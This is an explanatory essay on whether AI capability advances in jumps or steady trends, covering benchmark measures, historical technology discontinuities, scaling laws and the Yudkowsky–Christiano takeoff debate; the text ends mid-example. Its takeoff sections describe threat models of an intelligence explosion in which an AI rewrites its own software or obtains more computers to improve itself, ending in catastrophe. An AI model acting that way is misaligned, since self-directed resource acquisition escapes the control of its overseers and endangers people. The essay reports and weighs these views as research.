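# Non-linear progress in AI capability, and why technology, production and regulation advance at different speeds

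## What non-linear progress means, and the steps between an ability and its wide use

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is non-linear when the abilities of AI systems grow by unequal amounts from one year to the next. This covers both smooth, accelerating growth and a sudden leap with a single new model, so people who agree that AI progress is non-linear may still take different sides in the long-running dispute over whether it comes in jumps or follows steady trends. Another dispute is whether an advance in ability makes AI ready for wide use. A car that drives itself across a city on a good day shows an ability. Before it can carry the public, it has to do the same on bad days, a factory has to build it in large numbers, and a government has to allow it on the road. Technology (what a system can do), production (making and supplying the hardware it needs) and regulation (the rules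 that allow or forbid its use) can advance at different speeds.

### Four shapes of progress

The table uses invented numbers for the best score that any system has reached on some test, year by year.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | One-off jump | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| 3 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| 4 | 50 | 160 | 90 | 70 |
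| 5 | 60 | 320 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 70 | 640 | 110 | 130 |

The linear column gains 10 points every year, and the exponential column doubles. The jump column gains 50 points in one year and 10 in every other year. The last column shows a lasting change of pace, from 10 points a year to 30. A single reading can fit more than one shape. The exponential and the jump both stand at 80 in year 3, and the jump and the change of pace both stand at 100 in year 5. An observer therefore needs several readings on either side of a suspected break to identify it.

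Non-linear progress can still be continuous. A quantity that doubles every year rises more and more steeply on an ordinary graph, but it forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. If it starts at 10, its base-10 logarithms are 1.0, 1.3, 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.5 and 2.8, the same increase each year. Even steeper curves can be continuous. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous, and notes that world economic output over the last 10,000 years fits a hyperbola, a curve whose doublings come closer and closer together.

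A sudden jump in progress and a change in its pace can occur together or separately. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a collection of case studies from the history of technology, describes the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet that in 1956 put the airspeed record 19 years ahead of its trend. The record then grew by an average of 129 miles per hour a year, compared with 16 before. Growth in the land speed record also accelerated around the arrival of jet-propelled vehicles, from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year, but that record shows no jump of more than ten years against a straight line through the whole series.

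### The size of a jump, in years

AI Impacts measures a leap by how many years sooner it arrived than it would have at the earlier rate of progress. This lets it compare a leap in airspeed with a leap in a very different quantity.

jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

Suppose the last measurement, taken five years ago, was 600 units, and the value had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development now raises it to 800. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the jump is 95 years. The same calculation gives a jump of four years for the table above.

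AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* leaves the choice of earlier rate to judgment. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of task.) That choice can determine whether any jump appears. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships between 1637 and 1876 shows eleven jumps of ten years or more if one expects linear or exponential growth, and none if one expects hyperbolic growth. The result depends just as much on which quantity is measured. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per weight of explosive, but they brought no clear progress in energy per dollar. AI Impacts counts a jump as moderate from ten years and as large from a hundred. Those thresholds suit ships and bridges, but modern language models have a record only a few years long, so even a one-year jump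 is worth debating.

Whether a series of measurements contains a jump in this sense does not depend on what anyone expected. The Eiffel Tower was a jump of about 10,000 years in the record for the tallest structure ever built, but it can hardly have surprised the Parisians of 1889, who had watched it go up for two years. Steady growth, however, can surprise people badly. Someone who saw only the first two readings in the exponential column and drew a straight line through them would expect 70 in year 6, when the actual value is 640. Someone who tries a chatbot only once every two years sees two years of progress all at once. In chess, the rating of the best program shows no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018, even though computers overtook the world champion in that period.

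### How researchers measure AI ability

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks on which researchers compare AI models. Each one works only over a limited range of difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the example of two early language models, GPT and GPT-2, which would both score zero on the very hard mathematics problems of FrontierMath although GPT-2 is much the better of the two. Very strong models would likewise all do so well on an easy test that it could not rank them. The paper's formula for this is

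score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's ability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α a number for how steeply scores respond to ability, and σ the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Take α = 2 and let ability climb by one unit a year, from two units below the difficulty to two above it. The scores run 2%, 12%, 50%, 88%, 98%. Ability rose evenly the whole time, while the score crept, shot up and stalled.

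Because many models have taken several benchmarks, a computer can estimate every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty at once. Ho and colleagues did so with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the AI research group Epoch AI, uses this method to give each model a single score. Epoch AI has since revised the statistics behind the index, and *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a version with better-founded estimates of uncertainty. The index's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150, so 20 points is the gap between those two models. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had reached 166 by October 2026 without taking first place.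 A single score cannot show uneven ability, where a model does well on some tasks and poorly on similar ones. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on a benchmark that involves images.

The frontier is the best performance any AI model has reached by a given date. It moves only when a new model beats every earlier one, so a graph of it rises in steps even if research advances every week. In Epoch AI's index data, no model passed the March 2023 GPT-4 until Claude 3 Opus did at the end of February 2024. The margin was a third of a point, far less than the uncertainty in either score. The timing of releases partly explains the flat stretch and the steps that followed it.

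The time horizon, introduced by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, is the time people typically take over tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the results page of the evaluation group METR, describes the procedure. Skilled people and AI models attempt the same tasks. METR then fits an S-shaped curve to each model's success rate against the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person. The people start without prior context, like a new hire or a freelancer, and the tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A note by METR (2026) puts horizons for visual computer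 use 40 to 100 times lower, and gives the usual error as a factor of about two in either direction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that abilities are getting harder to measure as they grow.

The same models' progress over the same years can be correctly described as linear or exponential, depending on the measure. Ho and colleagues found that estimated ability (C) closely follows the logarithm of the time horizon, with horizon = exp(3.69C − 4.58) and an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Estimated ability at the frontier had been rising in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. According to the formula, that gain multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 every year.

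Equal distances on either scale may not be equally hard to cover. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A modest gain in ability across the easier range would therefore produce a large rise in a model's time horizon.

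Researchers can then decide which shape the data have by fitting curves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight, from one straight line to a hyperbola, by how well each predicts models that came out after the data used to fit it. One option uses separate straight lines for reasoning models and for all others, which allows for a jump and a change of pace at the same time. Reasoning models, the first of which appeared in September 2024, are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The option with separate lines did best on three of the four measures Epoch AI tried.

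### Why long tasks are hard

Suppose a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each step independently succeeds with probability p. The probabilities multiply, so the whole task succeeds with probability p^n.

| Chance of success at each step (p) | Ten steps | Fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% | 0.001% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 7.7% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 60.5% |

A seemingly small rise in accuracy on single steps, from 95% to 99%, lifts the success rate on ten-step tasks from 60% to 90%, and on fifty-step tasks from about one in thirteen to three in five. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n. The odds of success are even at between six and seven steps when p is 0.90, and at 69 steps when p is 0.99, so cutting the failure rate to a tenth allows tasks about ten times as long. If the failure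 rate per step halves at regular intervals, the length of task a system can manage doubles at the same intervals, which is exponential growth without any sudden jump in accuracy per step.

The multiplication holds only if failures are independent, and often they are not. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded six times in a row on fewer than 2% of the tasks. The formula therefore underestimates success on the kinds of work the model has mastered and overestimates it where the model lacks a necessary skill. It also leaves out error correction, so an AI agent that notices a wrong step and redoes it will get further than p^n suggests.

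### From an ability to wide use

Reliability, meaning how consistently a system succeeds over repeated and varied use, is one of several things that stand between an ability and the public. The steps, and the people who control them, are these:

| Step | What has to happen | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Method | A model or technique gains the ability | AI laboratories and academic researchers |
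| Product | Developers turn it into something that does a job dependably | Companies that build applications |
| Production | Suppliers make the hardware in quantity | Chip makers, manufacturers, builders of data centres, power companies |
| Permission | The law allows the use and settles who is liable | Legislatures, regulators, courts |
| Adoption | People learn to use it and organisations rearrange their work | Users, employers, professions |

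Much of this list comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who want people to treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies and argue that the later steps determine the overall pace. A guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, divides development into models and products. It divides diffusion, the spread of a technology's use through firms and society, into the learning that individual users do and the changes that organisations and laws must make. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give each stage its own measure: benchmarks for methods, studies of how much a product helps its users, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the last stage. A high benchmark score is therefore evidence only about the method. Law should be a separate step, because a regulator can refuse what every customer wants. Production,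 which is not among their four stages, should be one too, because some abilities need a car, a robot or a building full of chips.

Even without manufacturing or regulatory delays, a method can exist for a long time before a product brings it into wide use. Narayanan and Kapoor write in AI as Normal Technology that hardly anyone was using reasoning models nearly a year after their first release. Use rose sharply with GPT-5, which automatically chose the model for the user.

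The steps also don't have to come in order. Regulators license trials of things that are not yet products, and companies order chips for models that do not yet exist. Using a technology can also help improve the methods behind it. According to Narayanan, AI that has to learn by doing can improve only as fast as people let it do things, and with self-driving cars, for example, that process took decades.

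## The view that AI advances in jumps

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued since at least 2008 that AI is likely to advance in jumps. That year he debated the economist Robin Hanson about what the field calls takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. In a fast or "hard" takeoff, people would have little or no time to react. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people inventing and improving many technologies over decades or centuries.

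In a 2018 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defended a slow takeoff, meaning that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. In a written exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone. He expected no boom before then because regulation and slow adoption would keep earlier systems from changing the economy much. His case for a sudden change in the world therefore depends partly on new AI abilities being slow to come into wide use.

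Yudkowsky grants that nearly every breakthrough has precursors, but denies that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before the 1903 Flyer, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. No earlier company with 95% of the ideas behind Amazon is worth a tenth as much, and no cryptocurrency handled a tenth of Bitcoin's transactions a year before Bitcoin. These examples are individual winners, and a leap for one company or product can be too small to notice in its industry's total. Yudkowsky concedes that whole industries sometimes earn money on the way to a major technology.

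Lawrence Woods, founding chairman of the Solara Collective, gave a popular version of the view in *The non-linear reality of AI* (2026), published in South Africa's Mail & Guardian. He describes quiet plateaus followed by leaps that shock established companies, and he wants rules tied to models' measured capabilities, quarterly reviews and reserves of computing power. The article also promotes Solara's own programme for national AI capacity. Most of his figures, however, describe fast but smooth growth. The computing power needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, and the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. His case for leaps depends on emergent abilities, which appear absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and on his remark that one model upgrade can make many new tasks possible at once. A mechanism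 that explained the leaps would strengthen his case, and there are three main candidates.

### A new method starts a new trend

Suppose an old method scores 50 and gains one point a year, while a new one starts at 20 and gains ten. The new method takes the lead after a little more than three years, and from then on the record rises ten times as fast, but without a jump. If its developers instead keep the new method out of competition until year 5, it enters with a score of 70 when the old method scores 55. The record then jumps by 15 points, which would have taken the old method 15 years.

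Progress in superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, jumped and then continued at a faster pace. The highest temperature at which any known material superconducted had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and physicists took the accepted theory to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at about that temperature, and in 1987 a related one that worked at more than 90 kelvin. AI Impacts counts the 1987 material as a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. After that, the record rose by 5.7 degrees a year.

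In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky (2008) attributes some jumps to insight, by which he means knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Others come from cascades, where one advance makes the next possible. Farming led to regular trade, which led to records of debts, which led to writing. Even with constant effort, progress would be slow for long periods and then fast. He thinks programmers with an insight into intelligence could gain a sudden lead over everyone else.

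Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether AI had already made such a jump in the game of Go. AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky argued that it broke the trend in playing strength even though most of its parts were familiar. Christiano thought Yudkowsky greatly overestimated the break. Go programming had gone from single programmers to a large team at DeepMind, and Christiano roughly guessed that playing strength would look unremarkable after adjusting for the extra spending. If he is right, leaps like AlphaGo's come in neglected fields that suddenly attract money, and AI as a whole is no longer neglected. AI Impacts grants that if intelligence rests on one simple idea, finding it might well bring a jump, but points out that people have found many simple ideas before and jumps have still been rare.

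### Slow gains cross a threshold

A technology can improve for years on one measure without affecting a record because it cannot yet do what the record requires. In 1903 the Wright Flyer could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. With enough range, it would have put the record for crossing the Atlantic only about six years ahead of the trend. But a non-stop crossing was some 1,600 miles, and the first aeroplanes flew hundreds of feet. Range and speed both grew over the next 16 years, and when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in a converted bomber in 1919, the Atlantic record reflected all those gains in speed at once.

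The table gives the record speeds for carrying a military payload across the Atlantic that AI Impacts counts as jumps, from 1884 onwards.

| Year | Carrier | Speed in knots | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1884 | Steamship Oregon | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | Converted bomber, first non-stop flight | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 |
| 1957 | R-7 ballistic missile | about 10,000 | about 500 |

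A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so it has to start fast to land far away. It needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic. The first missile with enough range was therefore certain to break the speed record by a huge margin, and anyone who compared the trends in range and speed for rockets and aircraft could have predicted this. Steady trends in some measures can make a jump in another predictable.

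An AI that has to do a whole job alone must meet a similar entry requirement. AI Impacts gives driverless cars as an example. By the time they are safe enough to drive in all circumstances, they may be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when driverless cars become common. Where people and machines can share a job, the gains arrive earlier and more gradually. Drivers already use computers to find their way, so driverless cars should bring no jump in navigation.

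Yudkowsky's main evidence for a threshold in intelligence itself is the human brain. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares it with a chimpanzee's. The human brain is three or four times larger but has the same main parts. It grew gradually, yet at some point our ancestors became able to do things no other animal can, and eventually to reach the moon. Nobody knows what made the difference, so nobody can tell how near an AI is to a similar point. AI may also have passed the threshold already if the threshold was language, since today's models had some command of language from the start.

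Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for engineering or science, whereas AI developers are trying to make useful systems, so their systems should become useful earlier and in smaller steps. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection had added only a few genes to a chimpanzee-like design, so a small change must be able to unlock many skills at once, whatever evolution was selecting for. This is a good argument that such designs exist, but weaker evidence that AI researchers will find one suddenly after years of building less general systems that are already profitable. Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) itself calls the comparison with chimpanzees only a light suggestion of a threshold.

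There is also an economic reason to expect smaller jumps in value than in technical performance. AI Impacts imagines that guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets pass 500 metres a second. Manufacturers would then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might well jump, but the much better gun would also be much more expensive.

### AI speeds up its own development

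In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine far cleverer than any person could design still better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, turns this into a question about returns. When an AI puts its work into improving itself, how much further improvement does each improvement yield? If every round yields k times as much as the one before, the total is

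1 + k + k² + k³ + …

For k below 1, the total approaches 1 ÷ (1 − k), which is 10 when k is 0.9 and 100 when k is 0.99. When k is 1 or more, the total grows without limit.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. In the reactor, k was the average number of further fissions that each fission caused, and each added layer of uranium and graphite raised it slightly. With k at 0.9994, a burst of neutrons would have died away. At 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes, so it could grow about 16,000-fold in the 28 minutes that Fermi let the reactor run. The doubling took two minutes only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out late. If they had all come out immediately and k had still been 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

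The same physics applied below and above a neutron multiplication factor of 1. Fermi had calculated which layer would take the reactor past that point, so the abrupt change in its behaviour did not surprise him. Yudkowsky worries that nobody understands AI as well as Fermi understood uranium.

Yudkowsky sets out three possibilities for AI, which depend on k, the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. In the "fizzle", improvement gets exponentially harder and k is below 1. For example, if improvement is the natural logarithm of the work put in, 1,000 units of work yield 6.908 units of improvement, and adding those to the work raises the yield only to 6.915. In the "combustion", k stays just above 1 and AI gradually raises economic growth, much as science and investment have done. In the "explosion", k is well above 1 and each round is short, because the AI can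 rewrite its software or get hold of more computers without waiting for new factories. Yudkowsky argues for the explosion because people have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger or faster brains, while an AI could.

*Hard Takeoff* compares self-improvement with a bond. A constant investment that pays m a year returns y = mt after t years. If the holder buys more bonds with the returns, growth follows dy/dt = my, which gives y = e^(mt). With m = 0.1, fifty years give 5 without reinvestment and 148 with it. Reinvestment alone still produces a smooth curve, and a slow one if m is small. Yudkowsky argues that takeoff would be abrupt because the returns on self-improvement are unlikely to be balanced finely enough to keep growth smooth, so the process should either peter out or run away. More hardware could turn a process that was petering out into one that runs away. A slowly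 improving AI that obtained 10,000 times as much computing power might become only ten times as fast, but each later improvement would then have a larger effect.

Christiano agrees that AI would speed up its own improvement but doesn't expect this to cause a jump. He argued that AI should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are. Once AI has made the whole field twice as fast, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, all of them together would take 12 months, so even this continuous path would make research far faster than human speed within a year. In Christiano's account, people would first see a period of faster research. Yudkowsky doubts that this period would be long enough to matter. He estimated that AI would take a month, or possibly an hour, to go from mediocre to great at improving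 itself.

If each round of AI helping to build better AI needed new chips, chip production could slow the loop down. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines a loop that runs on better software alone, with a constant amount of hardware. A chip shortage would not prevent such a loop, if it is possible. AI Impacts is more sceptical, since feedback loops are common and very few become fast and strong enough to dominate the world. AI already helps to build its successors, as Woods told Mail & Guardian readers, so researchers can begin to measure how much it speeds up their work.

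### Jumps in the history of technology

Katja Grace and three colleagues at AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology. They gathered likely cases from their own knowledge, searches and other people's suggestions, and found historical figures for each. They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, and judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the jump to stand out.

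They counted 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Only 14 were clear and equal to more than a century of progress. Ten events produced those 14 jumps: the Pyramid of Djoser (about 2650 BC), the steamship Great Eastern and the first Atlantic telegraph cable (both 1858), the second cable (1866), the Paris Gun (1918), the first non-stop Atlantic flight (1919), the George Washington Bridge (1931), nuclear weapons (1945), the intercontinental missile (1957) and the 1987 superconductor. Twelve of the trends, or 32%, contained at least one of these jumps.

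A typical trend had about one such jump per thousand years, and jumps made up only 1.4% of new data points. But on average they accounted for about 14% of a trend's total progress, and 38% in the trends that had any.

Jumps also tended to come with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. If this holds more widely, further fast progress may follow a jump, and people who treat the jump as a one-off will keep underestimating the technology. However, the team made the comparison quickly and thought it needed a proper check.

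The percentages are rough upper limits for technology in general, because the team picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. They also combine records of very different importance. Sixteen trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of any size, while six trends closer to a product's main purpose averaged 0.3. The Great Eastern, for instance, never filled its holds and ran at a loss for years. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words and failed after about a month. A score on one benchmark resembles a single feature, and usefulness across many jobs is closer to a purpose, so the same pattern in AI would mean frequent jumps on particular benchmarks and far fewer in overall usefulness.

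The two AI trends in the collection had only small jumps. The largest in chess, in 2007, equaled a little over five years of progress. AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image recognition competition, was a few years ahead of its trend, but that trend was based on just two earlier years of results.

New methods and thresholds explain several of the ten large events, including the superconductor, the aeroplane and the missile. None of the ten came from a technology that sped up its own development, so the collection offers almost no guidance on self-improving AI. Before finishing its count, AI Impacts found none of the arguments for a jump around the arrival of AGI convincing, partly because it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years in any technology. The finished study has 15 events with clear jumps of that size, so the base rate is higher than AI Impacts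 had assumed, though still low.

### Steps in electronic components

In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) looked for jumps in a larger and more uniform dataset of 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components. They followed 29 measures of performance, such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each year, they took the level that only the best 1% of products exceeded and defined the frontier as the best such level up to then. They counted a rise of more than about 26% between one year's data and the next as a substantial advance, and grouped advances in consecutive years into one episode.

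Of 63 episodes, 49 (77.8%) lasted a single year. M'Hamdi and Jeong also examined 73 three-year periods that began with an advance. On average, the first year accounted for 79.3% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

Steady growth of 30% a year would instead form one long episode, and the first year would supply a third of each three-year gain. But steady growth of 20% a year would produce no substantial advances, so these figures don't measure how common slow, even progress is. Chance alone would also produce many one-year episodes. In a wider set of 204 measures, advances occurred in about 11% of the yearly observations. If they fell at random at that rate, 89% of episodes would last a single year. M'Hamdi and Jeong acknowledge that their definition of the frontier itself creates steps, and that they have not yet compared the data with models of smooth progress or of rare, random advances.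 They also chose the 29 measures by hand.

The advances were hard to forecast. For the wider set, M'Hamdi and Jeong built a model from four facts about the frontier's history, then added 20 about the products behind it, including competition between manufacturers and changes in what they offered. The extra data made the forecasts worse in 15 of 19 test years. When the larger model gave a 30% to 40% chance of an advance, one followed only 10% of the time. The catalogues contain no sales figures or prices, so better information about demand might still improve the forecasts.

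M'Hamdi and Jeong report that an older study of 14 technologies in four markets, Sood and Tellis (2005), also found that performance rose in steps, with stretches of little improvement between them. Performance did not follow a single S-curve, in which progress starts slowly, speeds up and finally levels off. If many technologies behave this way, a flat stretch is weak evidence that a technology has stopped improving for good.

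Components are at best indirect evidence about AI. AI models resemble components in that companies release both as separate products, so release dates account for some of the unevenness in both. But each component measure tracks one property of one kind of part. Yudkowsky's argument depends on gains that spread to many skills at once and on AI that improves AI, and the catalogues contain nothing comparable. The component records make it more plausible that AI's frontier will move unevenly from year to year, but they don't show how large its jumps might be. A 26% gain is small for AI, since it would take about six weeks at the yearly growth in time horizons that Ho and colleagues' formula implies.

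## The view that AI advances steadily and only appears to jump

Christiano expects AI to advance without large jumps because so many people are trying to build it. For most valuable things, a slightly worse version is easier to make than the best one and almost as useful. If enough people work on the problem, someone will finish the worse version first. By the time anyone builds an AI that can transform the world, others should already have built and sold AIs that can do nearly as much, so the last step should be small.

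### A slightly worse version comes first

Profit gives developers a reason to build a weaker AI first. If a laboratory can raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world, half that sum would probably have paid for an AI that could change much of the economy six months earlier, and its owner would have had six months of extraordinary profits. Christiano applies the same reasoning to self-improvement. If an AI could make itself vastly stronger in a day, an AI from years before could have done it in a month, and the takeoff would have started then.

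He also expects progress to come from many small gains. Ten improvements of 7% almost double performance, since 1.07^10 is 1.97. If one fails, the result is only 6.5% lower. The chip designer Jim Keller has described Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a series of S-curves, in which engineers replace each technique as its gains run out.

A new method is consistent with steady progress if it starts out worse than the old one. Christiano argues that in a large field, people usually notice the new method and invest heavily in it before it takes the lead, as they did with early cars and digital computers. Observers can then track how both methods improve and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. Small fields and secret projects are harder to track this way. If a team puts 20 years of combined work into a system before announcing it, outsiders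 will see a sudden leap even though the team saw gradual improvement.

Christiano estimated the size of the jump in Go. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. By DeepMind's figures, a later version of AlphaGo stood about 3,200 points above a leading program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took about five, which put Go 11 years ahead of the trend. Part of the gain came from more hardware, and he thought the ratings were somewhat inflated, but he still settled on a jump of about ten years, twice what he had first conceded. AI Impacts would class that as a moderate jump. He still attributes it to Go having been a neglected field.

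This explanation depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. When a start-up overtakes a large company, a critic can call it a leap in a crowded industry, while Christiano can call it a leap in a neglected niche. He replies that such cases contribute only a small share of technological progress, however one measures it. His rule therefore describes what usually happens, and Astral Codex Ten reports that he still gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

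Yudkowsky's sharpest objection is that knowing a worse version comes first tells us the order of events but not the interval between them. Before the first nuclear reactor that could sustain a chain reaction, he wrote, there was one that almost could, but only an hour earlier. Christiano expects the interval to be years because he expects heavy competition and steadily rising investment. His view would move towards Yudkowsky's if developers spent $1 trillion on AI research in a single year, when all earlier spending had come to only $100 billion. He also thinks a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused for a long time to use AI to speed up AI research, then suddenly agreed to. A long ban on such use could therefore cause a jump when it ended.

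### Steady progress can be very fast

The phrase "slow takeoff" is misleading, because Christiano expects AI to change the world sooner than Yudkowsky does. He thinks weaker systems will have enormous effects before the most powerful ones arrive.

*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. AI significantly beyond human ability follows within another year. If the share of jobs rose evenly, it would grow by a little over two percentage points a month, without a jump in any month. The post compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski.

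### Scaling laws

The best evidence for steady progress within AI comes from scaling laws, formulas for how a model's prediction error falls as computing power, data and model size grow. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Researchers measure its error by the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave 90% would have a loss of 0.11.

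In its simplest form, the law for computing power is

L = E + A ÷ C^α

where L is the loss, C the computing power used in training, and E the error that would remain with unlimited computing power, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers fit the constants A and α to the results of models they have already trained. If α is 0.05, ten times the computing power removes 11% of the avoidable error (L − E), and halving that error takes about a million times the computing power. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the avoidable error falls in a straight line. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, note that such curves extend over more than seven orders of magnitude, a range of more than ten million to one.

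Under the law, progress is smooth with respect to computing power, but not necessarily over time. If developers use ten times as much computing power every two years, the avoidable error falls by 11% each time. If a developer used a thousand times as much in the next model, the avoidable error would fall by 29% at once. This is one reason Christiano's forecast depends on investment rising steadily.

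The law also covers only the initial training. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that extra computing power still improves models at that stage, but gains come increasingly from techniques applied afterwards. One of these lets a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. A smooth curve for the initial training therefore accounts for only part of recent progress. Even during initial training, a steady fall in loss doesn't guarantee that particular skills will improve steadily.

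### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of emergent abilities. Performance on these typically stays close to random guessing as models grow, then rises well above it once they pass a certain size. The table lists some of the sizes at which abilities appeared. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and operations are the calculations used to train it.

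| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers with written working, after special training | LaMDA | 40 million | 9 × 10^19 |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Solving mathematical word problems step by step | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
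| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The last of these misled experts. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single worked example, and its developers suggested that its basic design might be why. Google's PaLM later succeeded without the changes they had proposed, because it was bigger. However, the comparison was between a PaLM of 62 billion parameters and one of 540 billion, which took about ten times as much computation to train. There was no model in between, so a gradual rise would have looked the same as a sudden one.

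Wei and colleagues stressed that an ability can appear at a different model size from the one in the table. In one experiment, extra training on written instructions made models of up to 8 billion parameters worse at new tasks and helped only a much larger model. Another team soon got the same ability from smaller models of a different design.

In 2023 the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden jumps in ability have a simpler explanation, the researcher's choice of measure. The same outputs from the same models can show a leap on one measure and steady improvement on another. In their addition example, as Quanta Magazine describes it, larger models got more and more of the digits right, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when only complete answers were scored.

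Steady progress can look like a jump when a task has many steps, because a task of n steps succeeds with probability p^n, where p is the chance of getting each step right. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer, one token per digit, and its loss per digit halves with every tenfold increase in computing power. Its chance of getting any one digit right is p = e^(−loss), and its chance of getting all ten right is p^10.

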